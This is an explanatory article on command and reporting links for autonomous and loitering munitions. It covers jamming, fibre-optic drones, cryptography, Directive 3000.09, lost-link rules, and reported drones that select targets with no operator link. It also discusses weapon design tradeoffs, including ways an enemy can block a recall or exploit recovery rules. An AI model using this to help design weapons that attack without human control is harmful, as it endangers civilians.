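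Fibre's main drawback is that the drone must carry its own cable, which limits its range and payload, as Dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains. Fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick, including its coating, weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 kilometres weighs about 1.4 kilograms and 100 kilometres about 7 kilograms, not counting the reel. Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese firm offers 100-kilometre reels on the Russian market, but the offer doesn't show that armed drones regularly fly that far. The cable can also snag or break, and a drone that circles for hours would probably tangle it. Fibre therefore suits a direct flight to a target better than a Harpy's long search.

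The cable also makes armies dependent on its manufacturers. China has more than 60 per cent of the world's capacity to produce optical fibre, according to *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅* (2026), a report by CNA, Taiwan's national news agency.

Jamming gives armies a reason to build weapons that can finish an attack without orders. Fibre-optic cable partly reduces that incentive by letting a person steer until impact. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones, so it seems not to cover a drone that a pilot steers into its target through a fibre. The cable protects the link between the pilot and the drone, but it does not protect against a hacked control station or a malicious pilot.

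### Cryptography in weapons stored for decades

The method a weapon uses to authenticate orders may also become breakable while the weapon is in storage. Large quantum computers could break many of the methods now in use, and in August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published its first three standards for cryptography meant to withstand them. Two of the three rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

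New methods can fail too. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a way for two parties to agree on a secret key, after it had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer. The design behind SIKE had been public since 2011, so experts had missed the weakness for about a decade, and a weapon may stay in storage much longer than that.

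Digital signatures give better protection than shared-key tags when the enemy captures a dud, but today's most common signature systems are more vulnerable to quantum computers. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out their private keys from the public keys. It would weaken shared-key tags much less, and longer keys would largely make up for that.

Time also affects the security of orders and reports differently. An enemy can record an encrypted report today and read it in 20 years if the cipher has been broken by then. A forged order has to reach a weapon in use, so a forging method discovered in 2046 can't affect a munition fired in 2026. But a munition built in 2026 and fired in 2046 will have to withstand everything codebreakers have learned in the meantime.

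If the algorithm is built into a chip that software can't change, loading new keys won't repair it. The owner can replace the chip, retire the weapon, or disable its command channel. Disabling the channel prevents forged orders, but it also prevents operators from calling off an attack. Replacement can be slow. Refitting the Predator and Reaper video links took years, even though those aircraft regularly returned to base.

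A new chip may not be enough, because the new signatures are much longer. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, an American lattice standard for signatures, produces one of 2,420 bytes. On a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, the old signature takes about 0.05 seconds to send and the new one about 1.9. In the earlier example of a diving munition, the abort took effect with one second to spare, so with the longer signature it would have come too late to save the car. Designers who need both speed and protection against quantum computers may prefer shared-key tags, with a separate key for each weapon.

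A weapon that accepts software updates is easier to repair, but it must authenticate the updates too. If that check depends on the broken algorithm, an enemy who can deliver an update could replace the agent itself.

### Unauthorised parties in Directive 3000.09

In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version of that clause refers only to minimising the probability and consequences of failures. Human Rights Watch criticised the removal of "control", arguing that the word covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A Pentagon official told a briefing for civil society groups that the department had removed the word for technical accuracy and because people had asked how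 control differed from judgment.

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive still requires hardware and software to be protected in proportion to the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This is broader than the old wording in one respect, because it covers jamming, which interferes with a weapon without gaining control of it. The 2023 version also requires monitoring to identify when changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for new tests of its resistance to interference. A newly discovered weakness in a weapon's cryptography would be a good reason for such tests.

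But the change also narrowed the robustness clause. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and enemy cyber-attacks among the causes of failure, but the 2023 version defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. An enemy who took over an armed drone and landed it without attacking anyone would cause no unintended engagement. The old clause clearly covered that case, whereas the new text covers it only through the separate provisions on interference.

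On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In his letter a week later, Gallego asked how the department would balance speed against the risk of foreign manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

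## What changes when an order can be acknowledged

Authentication lets a munition check that a recall came from its operators, but it doesn't show the operators that the recall arrived. If the munition has only a command channel, they never find out, but the munition sends no signal that the enemy could trace. A reporting channel lets it reply, and a reply of a few bytes can change what the operators can safely do next.

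### Repeating an order

Operators who can't get a reply can send the order again. If each transmission fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability that all n transmissions fail is

p^n

If half of all transmissions fail and the operators send a recall five times, the probability that none arrives is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Sending it 20 times reduces the probability to about one in a million. On a worse link, where nine in ten transmissions fail, the operators must send it 44 times to bring the probability below 1 per cent.

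If operators recall 40 munitions with five transmissions each, and each munition has a 3 per cent risk of missing the order, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one will miss it, and the operators won't know which one.

The formula also depends on independence, which means that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That is roughly true of brief, random noise, but a jammer that drowned out the first transmission is probably still running when the operators send the second. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a jammer blocks everything for the whole flight, and that otherwise half the transmissions get through as before. The probability that all five fail is then

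0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^5 ≈ 0.13

This is about four times the earlier figure. Twenty transmissions reduce it only to 10 per cent, and further repetition can't take it lower. A broken receiver on the munition has the same effect as the jammer. To do better against jamming, the operators must change something between attempts, such as the frequency or the transmitter's location, so that one jammer can't block every attempt.

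### What a reply adds

If the munition acknowledges the recall, the operators can stop sending it once they receive the reply. On the link where half of all orders fail, they would need two transmissions on average if every reply got through.

Replies can be lost as well as orders. Suppose each copy of a recall has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the munition, the munition answers every copy it receives, and half of its answers reach the operators. Each attempt then has a one in four chance of producing a reply that the operators hear. After five attempts, there is a 24 per cent chance that they have heard nothing, but only a 3 per cent chance that the munition has missed every copy. If they have heard nothing, the munition has still received the recall in about 87 per cent of cases. Operators who took the missing reply as proof of failure might shoot down a munition that had already turned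 away.

The value of a reply also depends on what triggers it. A radio can acknowledge an order as soon as it has checked the tag, before the agent has acted on the order. A later report that the munition has left the search area is better evidence that the recall worked. The reply also needs authentication, because an enemy who could forge an acknowledgement could persuade the operators to stop sending the recall.

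### The Two Generals problem

No number of replies can make both sides certain. The standard proof uses a puzzle that *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

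General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A can't be sure that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a reply. But B knows that A won't attack without the reply, so B needs confirmation that the reply arrived, and A must send a third message. A can't be sure that the third message arrived either.

To prove that this never ends, suppose some finite exchange of messages were enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must also attack whether or not the last message arrives. The last message therefore makes no difference, so the generals can drop it. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages remain. But with no messages, B doesn't know about the plan, so no finite exchange can be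 enough.

Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan. After the reply, A knows that B knows, and after the third message, B knows that A knows that B knows. Halpern and Moses call it common knowledge when every level of this endless series holds. In *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, Halpern divides the result into two theorems. One is that the delivery of a message over an unreliable link can never become common knowledge, even if every message gets through. The other is that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge.

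The result applies only when each side's action would be disastrous without the other's, so it has little bearing on most recalls. Suppose friendly troops want to cross a search area after the munition above it has stood down. One acknowledgement is enough, because the troops need to know that the munition has stood down, but it can stand down without confirmation that they are moving. If the acknowledgement is lost, the troops stay where they are and the munition has stood down for nothing, which does little harm.

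Two munitions that must reach a radar together, because its defences would shoot down either one alone, face the same problem as the generals. Their designers can't guarantee a joint attack and would have to settle for a high probability of one. If one munition sets an attack time, sends it five times to the other over the link where half of transmissions fail, and attacks whether or not it receives an acknowledgement, it will arrive alone about 3 per cent of the time.

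The proof also assumes that the generals have agreed on nothing in advance. If they had arranged the night before to attack at dawn, they would need no messenger. Weapon designers must likewise decide beforehand what the weapon and its operators should each assume when no message arrives, because neither can wait for certainty.

### Broadcasts to missile submarines

Navies have used agreed rules about silence for decades. A submarine on nuclear missile patrol listens for orders but normally sends nothing back. The Federation of American Scientists' *Submarine Communications Shore Infrastructure*, part of a 1995 US Navy plan, describes a continuous broadcast from 13 shore stations around the world. The broadcast carried 50 bits a second on each channel, and one sequence of messages normally lasted two hours.

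The very low frequencies in this broadcast penetrate only about 30 feet of seawater, so a submerged submarine had to trail a long antenna near the surface. A second system used even lower frequencies, between 40 and 80 hertz, which reach several hundred feet down but carry so little information that a code of a few letters took about 15 minutes to send. The Navy used this system as a "bellringer" to tell crews to come up for a faster broadcast.

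The US Navy repeated its messages to submarines instead of relying on acknowledgement. In the teletype era, it sent its submarine broadcast six times over twelve hours, and a submarine could come up for any of the six, according to a history of submarine radio from the Naval Submarine League, an American submariners' association. If a crew had an even chance of receiving each transmission, it would miss all six only 1.6 per cent of the time.

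The submarines stay silent partly because of physics and partly because of a lesson from the Second World War. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarine fleet, required every U-boat to report by radio every night. The reports let him concentrate his boats in front of Allied convoys, but they also let the Allies locate the transmitters and read the messages. By 1943, the Allies could steer convoys around the U-boats and send forces to hunt them.

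Rear Admiral W. J. Holland, a retired American submariner, told this story in the January 1988 issue of *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. He was defending the one-way broadcast. In the same issue, Kelley, an analyst for a defence contractor, attacked it. Kelley imagined a president who orders a submarine to destroy a command bunker and then sees that the bunker is still standing. The submarine may have missed the order, its missile may have failed, or the enemy may have sunk it. The president would need to know which, because repeating the order would help only if the submarine had missed it. Kelley added that operators must constantly repeat one-way messages, which makes an already slow channel slower.

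Holland compared the broadcast to the crop price reports that farmers hear on the radio every morning. Nobody expects the farmers to reply, but they still act on what they hear. He also argued that silence can carry information. Commanders ashore know that a submarine is in its patrol area because they sent it there and it hasn't told them otherwise.

This works only if trouble would trigger a signal, because a sunken submarine is otherwise as silent as a healthy one. John Weinstein explained in a late-1980s article, also for the Naval Submarine League, that American missile submarines carried a buoy that would automatically report their loss. Suppose a submarine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking on a patrol and its buoy works nine times out of ten. If the commanders hear nothing, the chance that it has sunk falls to about 1 in 10,000.

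The buoy doesn't solve Kelley's problem of an order that fails to arrive. Weinstein answered that an independent agency checked communications on every patrol and had found the links to submarines on alert virtually unbroken for two decades. GAO's *Navy's Strategic Communications System* (1979), a review by the US Congress's auditors, also found that the Navy could reach its missile submarines nearly 100 per cent of the time. But both findings describe peacetime. A nuclear attack could destroy many shore stations at once, so their failures, like those caused by a jammer, would not be independent. The auditors expected only one system to remain reliable in a war, a fleet of radio aircraft called TACAMO, and the Navy had let that fleet decline. By the time Weinstein wrote, TACAMO aircraft were flying continuously over both the Atlantic and the Pacific, which partly addresses the auditors' concern.

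Weinstein also argued that acknowledging a launch order would achieve little. The president still wouldn't know whether the missile had destroyed its target, and the submarine's main task would be to fire. He thought the submarine could safely send a quick report afterwards. That seems reasonable, because a launch already gives away the submarine's position, as Kelley pointed out. The American submarines could therefore report back, but did so only when the answer was worth the risk.

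British Vanguard-class submarines still follow a similar rule. A sailor's mother told the Royal Navy (2026) that she could send her son 120 words a week and that "it is all one-way". In Forces News' *Sub Life* (2026), one sailor says his family compared it to talking to a wall. Silence reassures only people who know what it is supposed to mean, and a chief petty officer says that older sailors have to remind younger ones to explain the rule to their girlfriends, because some have come home to find that a girlfriend left after hearing nothing for six months.

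The submarine arrangement is a poor model for recalling an autonomous weapon. If a launch order doesn't reach a submarine, the missile stays in its tube and the government can try again, whereas a weapon that doesn't receive a recall goes on to attack. Submarines also have trained crews, and the Naval Submarine League's *Command and Control of Submarines and the Supporting Communications* argues that they can manage with few messages because commanders at sea and ashore share the same plans, doctrine and culture, so each can predict what the other will do. An autonomous weapon has only the instructions and training that people gave it before launch, and its operators may be much worse at predicting what it will do.

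### The Tomahawk before and after its satellite link

Early Tomahawk cruise missiles had no link after launch. Lieutenant Byrnes, a strike officer on a US destroyer, wrote in a U.S. Naval Institute article (2005) that they flew to a single target planners had chosen in advance. A missile could abort its own mission if it calculated a poor chance of destroying the target, but nobody could redirect it. Commanders learned the result from satellite pictures or from people on the ground.

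The lack of a link was a bigger problem for the anti-ship version, which the Navy fielded in the early 1980s. Work explains in his paper for CNAS that the missile flew towards a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched with radar everywhere the ship could have reached since launch. A ship travelling at 30 knots can cover 15 nautical miles during a 30-minute missile flight, so the missile might have to search about 700 square nautical miles, which could also contain merchant ships. If it had received the ship's new position five minutes before arriving, it would have had to search only about 20 square nautical miles. A command channel with no return channel would have been enough, because a missed update would have left the missile no worse off than having no link. The Navy retired this version without ever using it in combat.

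The Block IV, a land-attack version, gained both channels at once. Byrnes describes how a controller can request a missile's estimated time to target, its chance of destroying the target and its self-test results, and use this information to decide which missile to redirect. In his main example, one missile hits its target, and a second, circling on its way to a less important target, flies over and photographs the damage. If the first target has survived, the controller redirects the second missile to it. If the controller could only send orders, they could still redirect the second missile, but wouldn't know whether the target needed another strike or whether the missile was working well enough to carry it out.

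The Navy demonstrated part of this in 2015 (Tomkins, *Tomahawk demos new cruise missile capabilities*, UPI). A missile launched from the destroyer USS Gridley sent fleet headquarters a picture of damage and then circled. Controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on a test range off California.

But an acknowledged order can still fail. The quickest way to redirect a Block IV is to send it new coordinates. Byrnes notes that the missile then flies straight there, regardless of air defences, terrain or airspace rules, so it could acknowledge the order and then crash into a hill.

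The missile's two-way link also wasn't ready when the missile was. *Tactical Tomahawk Weapon System (TTWS)*, a report on tests in the 2004 fiscal year by the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, judged the missile effective only if crews used it in the same way as the older model. DOT&E found problems with communications capacity, operator training and documentation, and recommended that the Navy not control missiles in flight until it had fixed them.

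The link gave an enemy more to attack, including the satellite network and the control systems on ships. In 2021, Navy testers tried to break into the control and planning systems, but they did not test the missile or parts of the planning centre for fear of damaging them. DOT&E's *Tactical Tomahawk Modernization* says the assessment therefore doesn't cover some kinds of attacker. The Navy tested upgrades to both systems in 2023 and 2024, and DOT&E's *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)* lists that assessment as classified. There is no good public evidence of how hard it would be to take over a Tomahawk through its link.

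The Navy had good reasons to treat the two cases differently. If an enemy detects a Tomahawk's transmission and shoots the missile down, the Navy loses one weapon. The latest version costs about $3.64 million, according to NAVAIR. If an enemy finds a missile submarine, it may destroy the crew and, by Kelley's count of the planned American fleet, 192 nuclear warheads. A Tomahawk is also more likely to need new orders, because the Navy wanted to use it against targets that appear or move at short notice.

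### Takeover and accountability

A reporting channel doesn't itself let anyone give the weapon orders, so the risk of takeover comes mainly from the command channel. Reports can even reduce that risk. They allow the random-number check against replayed orders, and operators may notice if the weapon reports a target that nobody assigned. If the link carries only orders, a forger could redirect the weapon without the operators knowing until the attack. But a two-way link usually needs more equipment and software, which gives an intruder more to attack.

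Replies also help investigators. Work argues that commanders must investigate any unintended attack on non-combatants, and his list of possible causes includes operator error, malfunction and hacking. Suppose a munition hits a bus ten minutes after its operators sent a recall. If the link could only carry commands, their log would show when they sent the order, but not whether the munition received it. An authenticated acknowledgement received before the attack would show that the order arrived in time, and investigators could concentrate on why the munition attacked anyway. If no acknowledgement arrived, they still couldn't tell whether the order or the reply failed to get through.

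| Arrangement | Stealth | Correction after launch | Takeover risk | Later accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link after launch | Best, because the weapon sends nothing and needs no ground transmitter | None | No orders to forge, but false navigation signals can still mislead the weapon | Launch instructions and physical evidence |
| Orders only | Weapon stays silent, but the control station must transmit | Possible, but operators can't confirm it | Forged or replayed orders, which operators may not notice | Shows what operators sent, not what arrived |
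| Reports only | Transmissions can reveal the weapon | None for this weapon, though operators can adjust the next attack | No orders to forge, but false reports can mislead operators | Shows what the weapon reported, but operators had no way to intervene |
| Both channels | Transmissions can reveal the weapon, so it may reply only when necessary | Possible, and operators can confirm it or try again | Forged orders and more equipment to attack, but reports can expose a takeover | Fullest record, with orders, replies and times, though a missing reply remains ambiguous |

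## What the weapon does when the link is lost

A weapon has lost its link when it can no longer exchange valid messages with its operators. Its designers must decide in advance what it will do then, and how long a silence must last before the link counts as lost. Silence could mean jamming, or only that the operators have no new orders to send. One solution is for the control station to send a short authenticated signal every second, and for the weapon to treat the link as lost after it misses a set number of these signals in a row.

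Suppose half of all signals fail at random, as in the earlier example. If the limit is five misses in a row, the munition will wrongly treat the link as lost about once a minute. If the limit is 20, it will make that mistake only about once in 24 days of flight. But with the higher limit, it would also follow its old orders for 20 seconds after a real loss, which is longer than its twelve-second dive.

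### Six rules

The most cautious rule is to hold fire and return. This suits aircraft that can land, and most loitering munitions cannot. It also depends on accurate navigation, which the RQ-170 drone may have lacked over Iran.

A munition can also hold fire and loiter until the link comes back, perhaps climbing to improve reception. This way, a brief interruption doesn't end the mission. But the munition will eventually run out of fuel, so its designers need another rule for when it does.

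Continuing to follow the last order works well for a missile flying to fixed coordinates, such as a bunker's. It is riskier if the target is a vehicle that can drive into a town. It is worst when jamming has blocked a recall, because the munition will then carry out an order that its operators have cancelled.

Under a rule to attack within preset limits, operators specify an area, a time window and some types of target before launch, and the weapon chooses among the targets it finds within those limits. The Harpy works this way throughout its flight. If a weapon switches to this rule only when its link fails, it starts choosing targets itself when its operators can no longer correct it.

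Under the last two rules, the operators lose the weapon. If the munition disarms itself, it can't explode, but the enemy may collect it intact with its keys and software. If it self-destructs, the enemy gets much less, but the blast and debris may hurt people below, and the operators could lose a working weapon because a hill blocked the signal for a minute.

Designers can combine these rules, for example by having a munition loiter for ten minutes, then fly to an uninhabited area, disarm itself and crash there. They can also set different rules for different stages of flight, such as loitering if the link fails during the search but continuing if it fails in the last second of a dive.

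The software must carry out any lost-link rule without an operator's help. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link during a test flight in southern Maryland. Its program should have brought it back to base. Instead, it flew about 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington, about 40 miles from the city, before its operators restored the link and ordered it home. The Navy blamed a software problem. Operators can't correct an error in the lost-link rule until the link returns, so this part of the program needs especially thorough testing.

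### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A weapon is fail-safe if it responds to silence or a fault by holding fire, and fail-deadly if it responds by attacking. Nuclear forces have used both designs.

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command adopted a procedure called Fail Safe, which it later renamed Positive Control. On warning of an attack, bombers would take off and fly towards the Soviet Union as far as an assigned point outside its territory. Each crew would turn back there unless it had received a coded order to continue, so a crew that missed the order because of a broken radio or Soviet jamming would also turn back. Commanders could therefore launch the bombers before they knew whether a warning was genuine, since a false alarm required no recall.

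However, the enemy could protect its cities by blocking the go order. The procedure also did not protect against a forged go order, so the bombers still depended on authentication. The Soviet government was not reassured, because it could not check that the crews would turn back. In April 1958 it complained to the United Nations Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders.

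The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure retaliation even if American missiles killed the country's leaders before they could order it. The journalist David Hoffman described it in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on it. Perimeter normally stayed inactive, but the leadership could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the high command, the power to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

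Silence alone could not start a war through Perimeter. The system also had to be activated and detect explosions, and officers still had to act, although it is unclear how free they would have been to refuse. Yarynich argued that the system made the world safer, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

His argument doesn't apply well to a loitering munition. Hills, worn antennas and steep turns break links every day, and the munition can't reliably distinguish them from an enemy attack. A fail-deadly rule might discourage an enemy from jamming, but only if the enemy knew about the rule. The munition might also mistakenly attack people who had nothing to do with the jamming.

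Fail-safe isn't always the less harmful choice. If a ship's last defensive gun holds fire because its link to the control room has failed, an incoming missile may kill the crew.

### The 2012 clause and its removal

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could therefore finish an attack on a tank that its pilot had chosen, but it couldn't then look for another.

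The clause was one of the conditions for avoiding a review by senior officials, so it does not seem to have been an absolute ban. A weapon that did not meet the conditions could still go ahead if three of these officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2023 version has no such clause. One possible reason is that the clause was redundant, since a weapon meant to choose new targets when its link fails is not semi-autonomous under the directive's definition. But the definition depends on what a weapon is intended to do, while the clause covered how it was designed. Suppose a drone meant to attack only its pilot's targets loses contact and chooses a new one because of a software error. Its design would have violated the old clause, whereas the 2023 text requires designers to reduce the probability of such unintended engagements to an acceptable level.

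The Department of Defense's 2023 text still requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its operators' limits to end it or obtain further input. The 2012 version mentioned only time limits, and the 2023 text adds limits on area and other conditions. The earlier version also required the weapon only to "seek" input if it didn't end the engagement. The new wording is stricter for a jammed weapon, which can seek input but can't obtain it, and so must end the engagement.

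This rule does not replace the old clause, because it applies only when the weapon can't stay within its limits. If operators have approved an area of 100 square kilometres for two hours, a munition that loses its link after ten minutes can keep choosing targets there without breaking the rule.

But such a munition would usually need senior review and approval. The 2023 directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from this review only if it has no mode designed to work as an autonomous weapon, and a mode that lets it choose new targets during jamming would count as autonomous. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

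Some operator-supervised defensive weapons are also exempt, including weapons that defend a base from a distance over a network. But their operators must be able to step in even if the weapon system fails, and the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure. So a remote weapon that keeps choosing targets after losing contact may not be exempt unless its operators can stop it some other way.

These rules are from the 2023 version, which the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, points out that the meaning of "appropriate" human judgment remains unclear when an enemy is disrupting communications. He wants the department to specify when commanders may take people out of the decision to attack.

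### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew with a Ukrainian drone team for six months from late 2024. He left disillusioned, partly because jamming so easily cut the link between pilot and drone. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces have since widely adopted software that steers a drone into its target after the pilot loses contact. The other main response to jamming was optical fibre, and Vivdych's figures for the National Guard show that it has also spread quickly.

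NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot steered it towards a moving car, selected the car on a screen and let go of the control stick after a red flash showed that the software had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car. The software can take over for the last 500 metres, which takes 20 seconds at 25 metres a second. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call off the attack during that time.

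The same software also helps when the link drops without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former drone operator, told Business Insider that the Hornet strike drone communicates through Starlink satellites but can lose the signal in a sharp turn or a steep dive, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026). The drone's target lock then completes the attack. Some drones can also navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with satellite maps.

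In a strike described in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a reconnaissance drone found a Russian vehicle and a commander ordered an attack from about 20 kilometres away. The strike drone's link was patchy, but it stayed locked on the vehicle. Other drones then confirmed the hit, so the commander did not need a final report from the strike drone.

All these drones keep following their last order. Ukraine used the same rule in June 2025 for Operation Spiderweb, in which it smuggled drones in lorries close to Russian airbases. 24 Kanal reports that when some drones lost their signal, they continued along programmed routes and struck their assigned targets. The rule works well against parked bombers but is harder to apply to a moving car, which may pass close to other traffic. If the software starts tracking the wrong vehicle, the pilot may be unable to intervene.

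### How common this is and how much the drones decide

In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find*. But the technology was spreading. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a news report from around the end of that year, reported dozens of such systems in Ukraine, with some installed in thousands of drones.

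Target lock was common by 2026. According to Axe, its large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front. Zhluktenko said in August that a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock, and NPR reported in October that dozens of units used the Lupynis. None of these sources gives a percentage. Ukraine makes millions of short-range drones a year, by Axe's account, so even several hundred thousand with target lock could be a minority.

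In most cases a person still chooses the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Marius Valle, 2026) reports that pilots still fly the drones manually and that neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry likewise says that AI takes control of its middle-strike drones only as they approach their targets. Such a drone would be semi-autonomous in American terms and would have met even the 2012 clause.

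The extent of the Hornet's autonomy is less clear. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the drone can apparently fly itself over occupied territory and identify targets before it strikes. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, would not comment on how the drone is piloted. Zhluktenko said that operators make the final choice of target. Both accounts can be true if the software proposes targets and a person picks one, but a drone that can already recognise lorries may need only a software change to attack them without an operator's approval.

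Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in June 2026 that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar with their links cut, set to attack whatever they found. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". He said operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His statements are the only public evidence for the test, and Small Wars Journal notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets.

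Better evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where Russian drones killed three civilians at a petrol station on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage found that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see its stored pictures of the terrain and its code for recognising targets. They believe an operator sends the drone to a place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then selects what to hit there, such as a propane tank.

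The evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters saw two of the recovered drones and photographed the computers inside. If the experts are right, jamming has led designers to build a weapon with no command link, instead of one with a rule for what to do when the link is lost. Like the Harpy, it can't receive an abort order even when nobody is jamming. The Harpy, however, looks for radar emissions, and far fewer kinds of objects emit radar than are shaped like a tank.

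Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza describes both sides' work as experimental and says that, until now, armies had used machine vision at scale only after an operator chose the target.

Mako warns that weapons with little or no link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make unlawful attacks harder to prove. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had some luck because several drones failed to explode and the manufacturer had left at least one computer unencrypted. They could learn what kinds of objects the software looked for, but a log of the operators' instructions and the drone's reports would have been much better evidence of why it attacked that petrol station.

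### How permission should return

Links often come back after a few seconds, and the weapon then needs a rule for what it may do. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its data link and reliable satellite navigation while smoke and decoys confuse its sensors. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the weapon gets a clean position reading. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, either change can restore full permission even though little else has improved.

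Oktenli proposes that when a necessary condition fails, a weapon should immediately lose every permission that depends on it, and regain those permissions slowly. To get one back, it would need good evidence that lasts for some time, confirmation from an independent source, a new instruction from an operator, or a combination of these. Heating systems use a similar method, called hysteresis. A thermostat that switched on at 19.9 degrees and off at 20 would keep turning the boiler on and off, so engineers leave a wider gap between the two temperatures.

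Suppose the munition checks its link and sensors once a second and starts with permission to attack. Seven checks give these results:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Symmetric rule | May attack | Hold | May attack | Hold | May attack | May attack | May attack |
| Three good checks in a row | May attack | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | May attack |

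Under the symmetric rule, the munition regains permission at the third check, loses it at the fourth and regains it at the fifth. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". If the munition needs three good checks in a row to regain permission, the bad fourth check resets the count, and permission returns only at the seventh.

Requiring three good results in a row instead of one greatly reduces the effect of random errors. If each check has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly giving a good result in bad conditions, and the errors are independent, a given three checks in a row will wrongly restore permission only 0.8 per cent of the time. But an enemy who controls the interference can make three false results in a row as easily as one, so a fixed count is not enough against a deliberate attack. This is a good reason for Oktenli's other two tests, independent confirmation and a new instruction.

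He wants designers to define the evidence a weapon needs for each kind of action, including navigating, tracking, proposing a target and attacking it. Lawyers and commanders could then review those conditions before the weapon enters service. He doesn't propose one number for every weapon, because a short-range defence against a wave of missiles may have only seconds to recover, while a munition circling near civilians can wait.

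A restored permission should also last only as long as the evidence that justified it. If the munition regains permission to attack a launcher, then loses sight of it behind a building and picks up a vehicle on the other side, the permission shouldn't carry over, because the vehicle may be a lorry. Oktenli would also cancel the permission if the navigation solution or the software version changed before the attack.

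Finally, he wants testers to try to make the recovery rule fail. They would switch jamming on and off and record what the munition is permitted to do at each moment, to see whether it regains permission too early. American policy already requires tests against jamming and other countermeasures, but he argues that testers do not yet have to record permissions over time as a standard measurement.

One objection is that an enemy who knows that jamming removes permission to attack will jam all the time to protect an area from attack. A slow recovery rule could make this easier. If the munition needs three good checks in a row, an enemy can keep it from attacking by spoiling every third check. Oktenli acknowledges that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

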